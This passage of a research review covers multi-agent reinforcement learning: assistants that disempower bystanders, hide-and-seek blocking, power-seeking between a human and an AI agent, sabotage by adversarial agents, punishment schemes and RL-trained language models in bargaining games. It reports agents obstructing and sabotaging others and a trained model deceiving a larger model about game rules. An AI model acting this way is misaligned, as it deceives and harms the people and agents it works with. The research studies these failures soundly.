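Because four hand-made worlds can't establish how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues generated many more environments by computer. The assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of them, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. In a separate test, they kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of the push-and-pull world and varied only the positions of the key and the goals. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

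The bystander lost influence because of the layout of the environment and the assistant's ability to change it. The second result rules out competition for the same square as the cause, since the bystander lost influence even when it and the user had different goals.

The percentages are not estimates for worlds in general, because the program that generated the environments gave the user little freedom at the start and the bystander plenty. It started the user in a square with few ways out, put boxes next to the user, and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route. It also rejected any layout where the bystander could not reach its goal. The assistant could therefore add a lot to the user's freedom and take a lot from the bystander's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck, but add that it can occur even when the user does not start trapped.

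Assistants with more abilities did not always do more harm, even though they can interfere in more ways. The theorem helps to explain why. A new ability makes disempowerment worse only if it leads the assistant to choose more local trade-offs, or more harmful ones. It can also provide a harmless way to help. Suppose a user is stuck behind a box, and the assistant can only push it into the hallway. If the assistant could also pull the box, it might be able to free the user without blocking the hallway.

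An assistant that walks around can also obstruct bystanders by standing in a hallway. One that moves boxes from a distance has more power over the boxes, but it takes up no space, so it can't block anyone this way.

A capable assistant can still harm bystanders, because it chooses the harmless action only when that action is also better for the user. Suppose that pushing the box raises the user's empowerment by 1 bit and lowers the bystander's by 0.7, while pulling it leaves the bystander's unchanged. The assistant will pull if that raises the user's empowerment by 1.1 bits, but it will push if pulling raises it by only 0.9. Restricting the assistant's actions does not solve the problem either. In the push-only world, the assistant was less useful to the user and did the bystander about the same amount of harm.

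### Empowering both people

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested them in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The researchers had expected this simple fix to fall short, but it worked much better.

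Across the 106 layouts, however, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, and the bystander earned significantly more. Yang and colleagues consider the user's loss a real drawback, because the assistant's job is to help the user, but they also suggest that an assistant that does not serve only the user might be better aligned with society's values as a whole.

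The user and the bystander don't have to be weighted equally. In Craft-World, a caring coefficient barely above zero was enough to get the key returned, and further increases helped the second agent less and less. Something similar might hold here. In the first world, the assistant could have spared the bystander without hurting the user, so a very small weight on the bystander would have made it do so. Yang and colleagues report results only for equal weights, so we don't know how much of the user's loss was necessary.

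Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe another rule that might suit bystanders better. Their agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing by leaving them better off. In their example, agents play with a doll and then leave it somewhere for the next agent. An agent that values the others' average return moves the doll closer to most of them. An agent following the no-harm rule leaves it where it was, because moving it would put it further from one of them. In Disempower-Grid, the joint assistant spent time improving the bystander's position in about half the layouts, which an assistant with this rule would have no reason to do. It would still need to estimate how its actions affect everyone present, which gets harder with more bystanders.

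### A bystander that never adapts

The most important limit of these experiments is that the bystander never learns. It follows the same route-planning program throughout, so it can't learn that the assistant tends to shut the hallway, or hurry through before that happens. It also can't move a box or ask the assistant to. A person would probably do some of these things, which would make the loss smaller than the experiments suggest. But learning could also increase the loss, because a bystander that learned to keep away from the assistant might give up parts of the world it could still have used.

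The leader in Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests raises the related question of dependence. A helpful assistant changes what its user has reason to learn, and a user that comes to rely on the assistant to open doors may do badly without it. This can't happen in Disempower-Grid, because its users are fixed and don't learn.

The choice of reference also matters more than it may seem. A random assistant pushes boxes about too, and sometimes it will block the bystander or free it by accident. Consider three made-up worlds, with the bystander's total empowerment under each condition:

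| World | No assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant | Disempowered, by comparison with the random assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 7 | 8 | No |
| C | 10 | 13 | 11 | Yes |

In world B, the trained assistant counts as harmless because it does less damage than the random one, although the bystander would have been better off with no assistant. In world C, the assistant counts as harmful even though the bystander is better off with it than without one. Anyone deciding whether to bring an assistant into a hospital ward would want to compare it with having no assistant, or with the equipment already there. That comparison could raise or lower the percentages.

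In the first hand-made world, the basic finding doesn't depend on this choice. The bystander did better than the user whether the assistant acted randomly or did nothing, then lost that advantage as the assistant learned.

We don't know whether the effect appears outside gridworlds, but the objective is already used outside them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a way to train language-model assistants to increase a person's empowerment, using only text written by people. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. These preferences measure what the assistant does for its user, so they would not reveal a loss to a colleague working on the same document.

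## When agents learn to obstruct on purpose

The assistant that shut a bystander in a hallway would probably have pushed the same box if the hallway had been empty. Other agents obstruct because hindering others increases their own reward, as when an agent in Gathering tags a rival to have scarce apples to itself. We can say that an agent obstructs on purpose if it would stop once its action no longer hindered anyone. This definition doesn't assume that the agent has intentions.

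Obstructing usually takes effort. Suppose an agent can give up k points of reward to make another agent lose h, and each point the other loses is worth v points to the obstructor. Obstructing is then worthwhile if vh is greater than k. If the obstructor gives up one point, the other agent has to lose more than one point when v is 1, and more than five when v is 0.2. If v is 0, obstructing is never worthwhile. An agent can gain from another's loss because of the rules of a contest, the layout of the world or the objective that a designer trains it on. With punishment, the gain comes later, if the target behaves better.

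### Blocking and counter-blocking in hide-and-seek

In a contest, the rules make one side's loss the other side's gain. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

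At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite, so teammates shared a goal that conflicted with the other team's. The agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team scored, so the hiders could build without losing any reward. Over the remaining 144 steps, a hider earned 288 more points by staying hidden throughout than by being in view throughout, and a seeker earned 288 fewer.

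The agents learned by PPO, playing against copies of themselves. Each team found ways to block the other, and then ways around the other's blocks:

| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
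| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Agents could ride a box because they could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they gripped moved with them. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage.

Each new way of obstructing gave the other team a reason to learn something it had not needed before. Seekers have little use for a ramp, for example, until the hiders are behind a wall of boxes. The researchers call this an autocurriculum because the competing agents create new tasks for each other without a designer planning them.

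The hiders also had to cooperate to obstruct the seekers. They often carried separate boxes to the same building site. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Even so, one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock everything. This probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered how to stop the box riders.

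The agents had a reason to obstruct each other from the first episode, but they took tens of millions more episodes to learn how. Whether they learned also depended on the training settings. Agents reached the stage of locking the ramps with the standard batch size or half of it, but never with a quarter or an eighth. In the donation game, by contrast, small batches had helped Geng and colleagues' agents escape from mutual defection. When Baker and colleagues made the worlds less varied, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders ran away, using boxes as moving shields.

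The researchers doubt that this environment has a seventh stage, so their result does not show that such an arms race continues indefinitely. Agents also exploited errors in the simulated physics, so some of the later strategies are specific to this environment.

### What a position is worth before the goal is known

Hiders and seekers obstruct each other because their rewards are opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, looked at whether agents with unrelated goals might also have reason to get in each other's way. They used a quantity called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It measures how much reward an agent can expect from a position, averaged over many goals it might have:

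POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula leaves it out because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average reward per step, so an agent that gets 0.7 at every step has a POWER of 0.7.

The researchers drew every reward at random between 0 and 1. For an agent with a discount factor close to 0, only the next step matters. If it can choose among n squares with independent rewards, the best of them has an expected reward of n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two squares and 0.8 for four. A junction is therefore worth more than a dead end, even before the agent has any particular goal.

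With two agents, the value of a position also depends on what the other one does. Harris and simonsdsuo called their agents H, for a human, and A, for an AI that learns much faster. Their calculation had five steps:

1. Draw a random reward function for each agent, with a separate reward for every combination of the two agents' positions.
2. Find the best policy for H while A moves at random.
3. Keep H's policy fixed and find A's best reply to it.
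4. Calculate each agent's expected return from every combination of positions.
5. Repeat with new reward functions and average the results.

This gives two numbers, H's POWER and A's POWER, for every combination of positions. If the correlation between them is 1, the combinations that are good for H are also good for A. If the correlation is negative, combinations that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

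When the two agents always had identical reward functions, the correlation was exactly 1. This follows from the set-up, because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment. With independent reward functions, it was about −0.5 on a three-by-three grid. The researchers then moved to a maze with 31 open squares, which has 961 combinations of positions if the agents can share a square. All four correlations for independent goals were negative:

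| Discount factor | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, physical blocking made the two sets of values slightly less opposed. When the agents stand side by side, each takes away one of the other's moves, so both prefer to stay apart. In one example, when the agents could pass through each other, H had a POWER of 0.680 with A next to it in a corridor and 0.653 with A further away at a junction. When they could not, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so H had more POWER with A further away.

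For far-sighted agents, blocking had the opposite effect. A's POWER was highest when H stood in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to shut it in. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above 0.9. A less patient agent gives too little weight to the later benefits of confining H.

The researchers also estimated how similar the two agents' goals must be to remove the conflict. They gave the agents identical reward functions in a fraction β of the draws and independent ones in the rest. On the small grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until β reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on this way of mixing the two cases.

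### Why unrelated goals conflict in the maze

A negative correlation does not by itself mean that A has a reason to obstruct H. When the agents could pass through each other, A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. The correlation was still negative because A had more options at a junction, and H did worse when A had more options. A clearly benefited from restricting H only when the agents were far-sighted and could block each other.

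That benefit probably comes from how the researchers defined the rewards. Each reward is assigned to a combination of the two agents' positions, so whenever H moves, the rewards available to A change. By keeping H in a corridor, A gains more control over which combinations occur. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, and the agents could pass through each other, neither would affect the other, and the correlation over the 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The agents' goals are independent in that knowing one reveals nothing about the other, but each agent's reward still depends on where the other stands.

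All these values are for agents that follow the best policies the researchers could compute. No agent learned by trial and error to shut another one in. POWER is an average over many goals, so an agent A with one specific goal might have no use for the corridor.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal rather than systematic. They point out that real rewards are often much sparser than numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In early tests, the results depended quite strongly on how A behaved while H was choosing its policy. H never adapts to the A it actually meets, so the calculation covers only an extreme case in which A has all the advantages of learning last.

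### Sabotage that also hurts the saboteur

An agent can learn to obstruct a partner even when both would gain from working together, if its designer rewards it for the partner's failures. Designers do this in adversarial training, where one agent, the adversary, looks for weaknesses in another, the victim, so that the victim can learn to correct them. This works well in contests, where a strategy that beats the victim is also a good way to play.

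In a cooperative game, the easiest way to lower the victim's reward is to ruin the game for both. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate this with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
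| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. The adversary also gets −1, but its training objective leaves out its own payoff (k is zero, in the terms used earlier), so it favours any harm to the victim, whatever its own loss.

The same thing happens in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare soup in a shared kitchen. To produce cooks with different ways of working, a method called adversarial diversity trains several pairs, rewarding each cook for doing well with its own partner and badly with cooks from other pairs. In a small kitchen, the trained cooks scored 240 with their own partners and only 1.25 with others. A cook paired with a stranger stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish, and the resulting gap in scores could be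 mistaken for the diversity the method was meant to produce.

CoMeDi, a later method meant to prevent such sabotage, did no better, with scores of 220 and 2. It is designed to make games with a partner and games with a stranger look alike, so that a cook cannot tell when to sabotage. But in the small matrix game, agents have nothing to observe and still benefit from sabotage.

Lauffer and colleagues confirmed that this was sabotage by adding an obvious way to do harm. They used STORM, a gridworld where two agents score by presenting coins of the same colour, and deducted 0.1 from both agents' rewards for every step that either stood on one corner square. Agents trained with CoMeDi learned to go to that square when paired with an unfamiliar partner, although this lowered their own reward too.

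### Requiring the adversary to be rational for some partner

Lauffer and colleagues address this by restricting the adversary to policies that would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. The adversary may still pick whichever of these policies is worst for its actual victim.

In the matrix game, suppose a partner plays A with probability p. Playing C then earns p on average, D earns 1 − p and E earns −1. At least one of C and D always earns 0.5 or more, so E is never the best choice and the rule excludes it, leaving C and D. If the victim plays A 80% of the time, the adversary plays D and the victim gets 0.2. The victim can improve by playing B more often, so it can now learn something from the attack. If it plays A and B equally often, it gets 0.5 against any rational adversary.

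In a larger game, nobody can check a policy against every possible partner. The researchers' method, Rational Policy Gradient, instead gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns to maximise its own reward.
2. The manipulator works out how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns, much as a LOLA agent does.
3. It adjusts its behaviour so that the adversary learns a policy on which the victim does badly.
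4. The victim plays with the adversary and learns to cope.
5. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

In the matrix game, a manipulator facing a victim that always plays A would play B. The adversary learns to respond with D, which is the right move with the manipulator but the wrong one with the victim. It never receives a reward for harming anyone. It also plays a small share of its training games with the victim, since otherwise it might do badly with the victim only because it had never played with such a partner.

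With this restriction, the cooks in the small kitchen scored 240 both with strangers and with their own partners. The earlier low scores had come almost entirely from sabotage, because the kitchen allows very few truly incompatible ways of working.

The method could also find real weaknesses. The researchers trained a rational adversary against a cook that scored 240 with a copy of itself, and the score fell to 4.6. The cook had learned to pass its partner clockwise, while the adversary passed anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move. Passing anticlockwise is reasonable with a partner that does the same. An ordinary adversary blocked the plate dispenser instead, which reveals nothing about the cook.

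To test how well victims held up, the researchers used a version of STORM in which agents could not see each other. One rational attack minimised the victim's reward. Another, based on regret, looked for a policy with which a second agent did well and the victim did badly. The victims' average rewards were:

| Victim's training | At the end of training | Rational attack | Regret-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
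| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based, rational adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training left the victim unable to score at all, because it had faced only a saboteur. In the first row, an agent that had trained only with copies of itself seemed almost immune to one rational attack but did very badly against the other. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no weakness.

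Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their method always arrives at rational policies. It is also slow; adding manipulators roughly tripled training time in the diversity experiments.

Rational adversaries can still be harmful. In the researchers' version of Chicken, two cautious players get 0 each and two daring players get −10 each. If only one dares, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. The adversary always dared, with or without the restriction, because daring is the best choice against a cautious partner. The restriction removes sabotage that would be a mistake with every partner, but not obstruction that benefits the obstructor.

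### Paying to punish a defector

Punishment also harms both sides at first, because the target loses reward and the punisher gives something up to inflict that loss. It can still be worthwhile if the target then cooperates. In a group, however, everyone benefits from the target's better behaviour, but only the punisher gives something up to bring it about, so each agent does better if another does the punishing.

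Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, get around this by fixing the rule for punishment in advance. Before learning how to play, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The network assigns every possible action a probability, with higher values for more harmful actions. The rest is a formula:

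- An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
- The severity w of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any action.
- The chance p of punishing a defection starts at 1. It later equals 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed.
- When an agent punishes, the target loses w × δ and the punisher pays w × c.

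Punishment has failed in a period if defections are still common and no rarer than in the previous period, or if they are about as frequent as their average so far.

Suppose another agent has four possible actions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two exceed 0.25 and count as defections, with severities of 1 and 0.6. If δ and c are both 1.1, punishing the second action takes 0.66 from each of the target and the punisher. If there have been only four periods and punishment failed in three of them, the punisher now punishes only a quarter of defections.

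Tang and colleagues calculated how large the fine must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game. Each of five agents can put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own money, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the four other agents each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing is better when 4δ is greater than 0.4, so each fine must be above 0.1.

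The reward c that an agent loses by punishing others does not appear in this condition, because the agent loses it whether or not it contributes. In the simulations, however, c did affect cooperation. With a fine of 0.3 or more, agents cooperated fully at every value of c up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only when c was 0.4 or less. The calculation gives the incentive to contribute, but agents have difficulty learning from a weak incentive when they are also losing reward by punishing.

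The researchers then tested the method in four gridworlds:

- In the Coin Game, the fine was 1.1, so stealing a coin worth 1 left the thief with −0.1.
- In a snow-clearing game, clearing a pile gave all four agents 6 and cost the one that cleared it 4. Two fines of 2.1 were enough to cancel what an agent saved by leaving the work to others.
- In a Stag Hunt, at least two agents had to hunt together to share 10 points, while a hare gave a lone hunter 1.
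- In a foraging game with 12 agents, a few could pick forbidden berries worth 4. Doing so permanently lowered the value of the common berries from 3 to 1.

Agents using the method learned to cooperate in all four. They left each other's coins alone, cleared all the snow, hunted stags and kept off the forbidden berries. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The groups' combined rewards were:

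| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Always punish defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

These totals leave out the fines and what the punishers gave up to impose them, so they do not measure everything agents lost in reaching cooperation. Fines become rare once agents seldom defect, but the early losses could be large.

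Agents that punished at random achieved very little, so the benefit came from punishing the right actions. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference against agents that learn, because they soon stop defecting anyway. It helped against a programmed opponent that always defected, because the agent gradually stopped wasting reward on punishment. A defector can therefore escape punishment by ignoring it for long enough. An opponent that foresaw this might keep defecting on purpose, but Tang and colleagues tested only fixed opponents and ordinary learners.

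Worse offences drew harsher punishment. In a modified public goods game, giving nothing received a weight of 1, two levels of partial contribution received 0.79 and 0.70, and a full contribution received 0. However, the predictor measures only harm to the punisher, so in a contest over food it might treat a rival that reached an apple first as a defector.

The agents learned which actions hurt them and how to behave under the threat of a fine. They did not learn that punishing was worthwhile, because the formula determined when they punished, and the researchers chose fines large enough to offset the gains from defecting. Results from the comparison methods suggest that this mattered a great deal. Several methods let agents choose punishment as an ordinary action, and in the Coin Game those agents did not learn to use it effectively. Another gave agents extra reward for punishing in line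 with the group. Its two agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. The envious agents in Harvest did learn to fine others, but their envy gave them an immediate reason to do so.

### Hindering by design

A designer can also tell an agent directly to hinder another and leave it to plan how. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, build on a model called a Social MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent counterpart of a Markov game. In a Social MDP, an agent's reward is

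reward for its own goal + w × its estimate of the other agent's reward.

The weight w on another agent's reward, used in the donation game, can also be negative here. The agent helps the other if w is positive, ignores it if w is zero, and hinders it if w is negative.

The 2021 version adds competition, coercion and exchange, in which the right behaviour depends on what the other agent is trying to do. For example, an agent in competition works against a rival that wants to hinder it but sides with one that wants to cooperate. The agent doesn't know the other's intentions, so it estimates them from the other's moves and updates the estimate as it goes.

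The researchers tested this with two simulated robots on a ten-by-ten grid, each with the goal of pushing an object, such as an axe or a log, to a certain place. The robots had no training in any of the five kinds of interaction. They had a model of how the world worked and calculated their best actions from their rewards. Twelve people watched videos of 72 scenarios and rated which interaction they were seeing. Their most confident answer was right 82% of the time overall, 95% of the time for hindering and 62% for competition.

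The robots were therefore recognisably obstructive without having learned to obstruct. The other experiments divide the work between designer and agent in different places:

| Case | What the designer specified | Where the obstruction came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Opposed rewards for the two teams | Agents learned how to block and counter-block |
| Multi-agent POWER | Unrelated rewards drawn at random | Researchers calculated that blocking would be valuable |
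| Sabotage in Overcooked | Reward for doing badly with strangers | Agents learned to block the plate dispenser |
| Adaptive punishment | The fines and the rule for imposing them | A formula imposed fines on actions that agents had learned to recognise as harmful |
| Social MDPs | A negative weight on the other's reward | Agents planned how to hinder |

The designers had rewarded both the hiders and the cooks when another agent failed. The agents learned how to cause those failures by trial and error, and some of their methods surprised the designers.

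## Language models trained by reinforcement in bargaining games

Most of the gridworld agents started training with random behaviour, so they had no habit of cooperating to lose. A language model has already learned from a lot of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful. Many such models cooperate readily in their first social dilemma, but when researchers trained several of them, each on its own rewards, all ended up playing greedily.

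### How cooperative the models are beforehand

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without writing out any reasoning. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated at least 99.9% of the time, whether they saw no past rounds or the last 80. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round but only 25% when it saw 80.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, looked at how cooperation differs between stages of a model's development. They took seven lines of models and compared three versions of each: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version that has also learned to imitate demonstrations; and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In one of the seven games, each player could contribute a point to a pool, which then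 grew and paid out equally to everyone. When players could see the last 40 rounds, they contributed this often:

| Points a player loses by contributing 1 | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.4 | 58.6% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.6 | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

The base models contributed more often than the later versions but hardly responded to the cost. A player choosing at random would contribute half the time, so the base models' higher rate may come more from inattention than from generosity. The later versions contributed less as the cost rose.

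Most of the difference, and most of the effect of memory, was already present after the models had learned from demonstrations, before any reinforcement. Across six games, showing players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after demonstrations and 11 after preference or reward training. But later training does not always lower cooperation. In one model line that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised it again.

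### Three games about taking too much

Liu and colleagues tested existing models without training them on the games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models on three games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Each game has two players, called Alice and Bob, and lasts ten rounds.

One game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The instructions label the two actions A and B and never name the game, so that a model cannot just repeat what it has read about the dilemma.

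In the item-splitting game, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its type, and both players can see all the values. The players value at least one type differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. They simultaneously state how many of each type they want. If the requests for a type add up to more than ten, each player gets a share of that type in proportion to its request.

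Trust-and-Split has only one type of item, ten coins, but adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. Both players then see both hands and both requests before the next round.

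Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has rock, so Alice has the winning hand. Three possible results are:

| Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last row could occur if Bob convinced Alice that he had scissors. Compared with the second row, his lie would give him 5 more points and her 50 fewer. But she would find out at the end of the round and could punish him in the next.

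By asking for nothing, Bob gives up 5 points and gives Alice 50. Each player can expect to be in Bob's position half the time, so over many rounds this is a donation game with a cost of 2.5 and a benefit of 25. The average payoffs per round in the three games are:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player facing a cooperator | Cooperator facing a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
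| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Item splitting | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

A player who helps gives up about a quarter of what the other player gains in the item-splitting game, and only a tenth in Trust-and-Split. If players reciprocated, even quite impatient ones would have reason to cooperate.

### How the models learn from a game

The researchers kept each language model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. In their basic method, both players are the current version of the same model, and each learns only from its own reward:

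1. Deal the hands or values for a whole game, then play that same deal several times.
2. For each turn, work out the player's return from then on.
3. Subtract the average return from the same turn in the other plays of that deal.
4. If the result is positive, make the words the player wrote in that turn more likely. If it is negative, make them less likely.

Suppose a player earns 340 points from some turn onwards, and in three other plays of the same deal it earns 300, 300 and 260. The average of the other three is about 287, so training reinforces what the player wrote in that turn with a strength of about 53, the difference. Comparing plays of the same deal removes much of the luck. Otherwise, a player dealt seven winning hands would seem to have played well whatever it did.

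Both players are therefore independent learners. A player that asks for more coins gets more, so training rewards it immediately. The loss comes over many updates, as its partner also learns to ask for more. The comparison never captures that loss, because the partner's policy is the same in every play of a deal.

### Honest messages and greedy requests

Piche and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the item-splitting game, the models learned to make the highest request for every item, including those the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other truthfully which hand they held and then both asked for all the coins. The messages may have stayed honest because a player gains nothing by lying to a partner that will ask for everything anyway.

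Only some of these models initially cooperated in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models scored better than greedy players for a while, then their scores collapsed. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores in those games and became greedy without first cooperating, so in those runs reinforcement learning failed to produce cooperation rather than destroying it.

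The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that did not learn during the games. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the large one's expense. In these games it did learn to lie, though about the rules rather than its hand. When it held scissors and the other player held rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the example the researchers examined, its reasoning was mostly arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it.

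The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 training steps, in a single run. Both OpenAI models were set to low reasoning effort, and they might have detected such a simple lie with more reasoning. The result still shows that a model trained against a cooperative one can easily exploit it.

### Three ways of rewarding the same model

The researchers next changed what the Qwen model learned from. One version received the sum of both players' rewards. Another used Advantage Alignment, the method from the Coin Game that favours actions good for the partner when the interaction has gone well. In Trust-and-Split, the average points per round were:

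| Trained on | With a copy of itself | Facing a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. They scored even less than the 25 points a simple cooperator would get by asking for all the coins whenever it had the winning hand. So they must have asked for fewer than all the coins in some of the rounds where the coins were worth most to them.

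Under the donation game's rule, any weight above 0.1 on the partner's reward makes it worthwhile for the agent to concede the coins, even to a greedy partner. The summed reward sets this weight at 1, and lowering it to 0.2, for example, would still leave the agent open to exploitation.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint payoff but were harder to exploit. Against a greedy agent, they scored only 1.3 points per round less than they would have by playing greedily themselves. They also took advantage of agents trained on the summed reward, scoring 44.9 points while those agents scored 37.1. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

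The average of 41.6 combines two quite different outcomes. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behavior and scored about 27.5 points, so the other six must have averaged about 46 of a possible 50. Models in the failed runs also tended to lose the ability to write their requests in the required format.

Advantage Alignment agents spent half their training games facing earlier versions of themselves. Without these partners, they became greedy in the item-splitting game. When the researchers kept the partners but removed the Advantage Alignment term, the agents ended up greedy in every run. Weis and colleagues did get ordinary reinforcement learning to produce cooperation by varying the partners, but their pool contained players with randomly chosen strategies, so it was much more varied than a set of earlier versions of one model.

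Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two splitting games, where it is harder to tell what counts as a defection.

The method may not transfer easily to other models. When the researchers tried it on Olmo3 7B without adjusting the settings, all three runs ended in malformed text. Three of the inventors of Advantage Alignment took part in this work, so it does not settle the doubts Lee and colleagues raised when they failed to reproduce the original results.

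### Checking for somebody else's danger

A greedy player in these games takes something its partner wants. A language model working in a team can also fail to help by skipping a check that matters only to a colleague. Economists use the term moral hazard when effort is hard for others to observe and the agent making it receives only part of the benefit. Malenfant's experiment with scripted partners, described with the shared key, tested the temptation to skip such effort in isolation. In the full game, two copies of a model play without a script.

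Each agent has a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and take a 0.10 penalty to discover its partner's unsafe option. If it investigates, it can post a warning. Both agents then choose from their own lists. An agent gets 0.15 for choosing its best safe option, and each gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

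If warnings always get through and an agent without one chooses wrongly, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner investigates | Partner takes the easy reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent investigates** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Agent takes the easy reward** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which fear of investigating alone is a strong deterrent, so an agent should investigate only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will too. If the fee rises above 0.15, an agent does better by taking the easy reward even when its partner investigates, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither investigates, even if they could trust each other.

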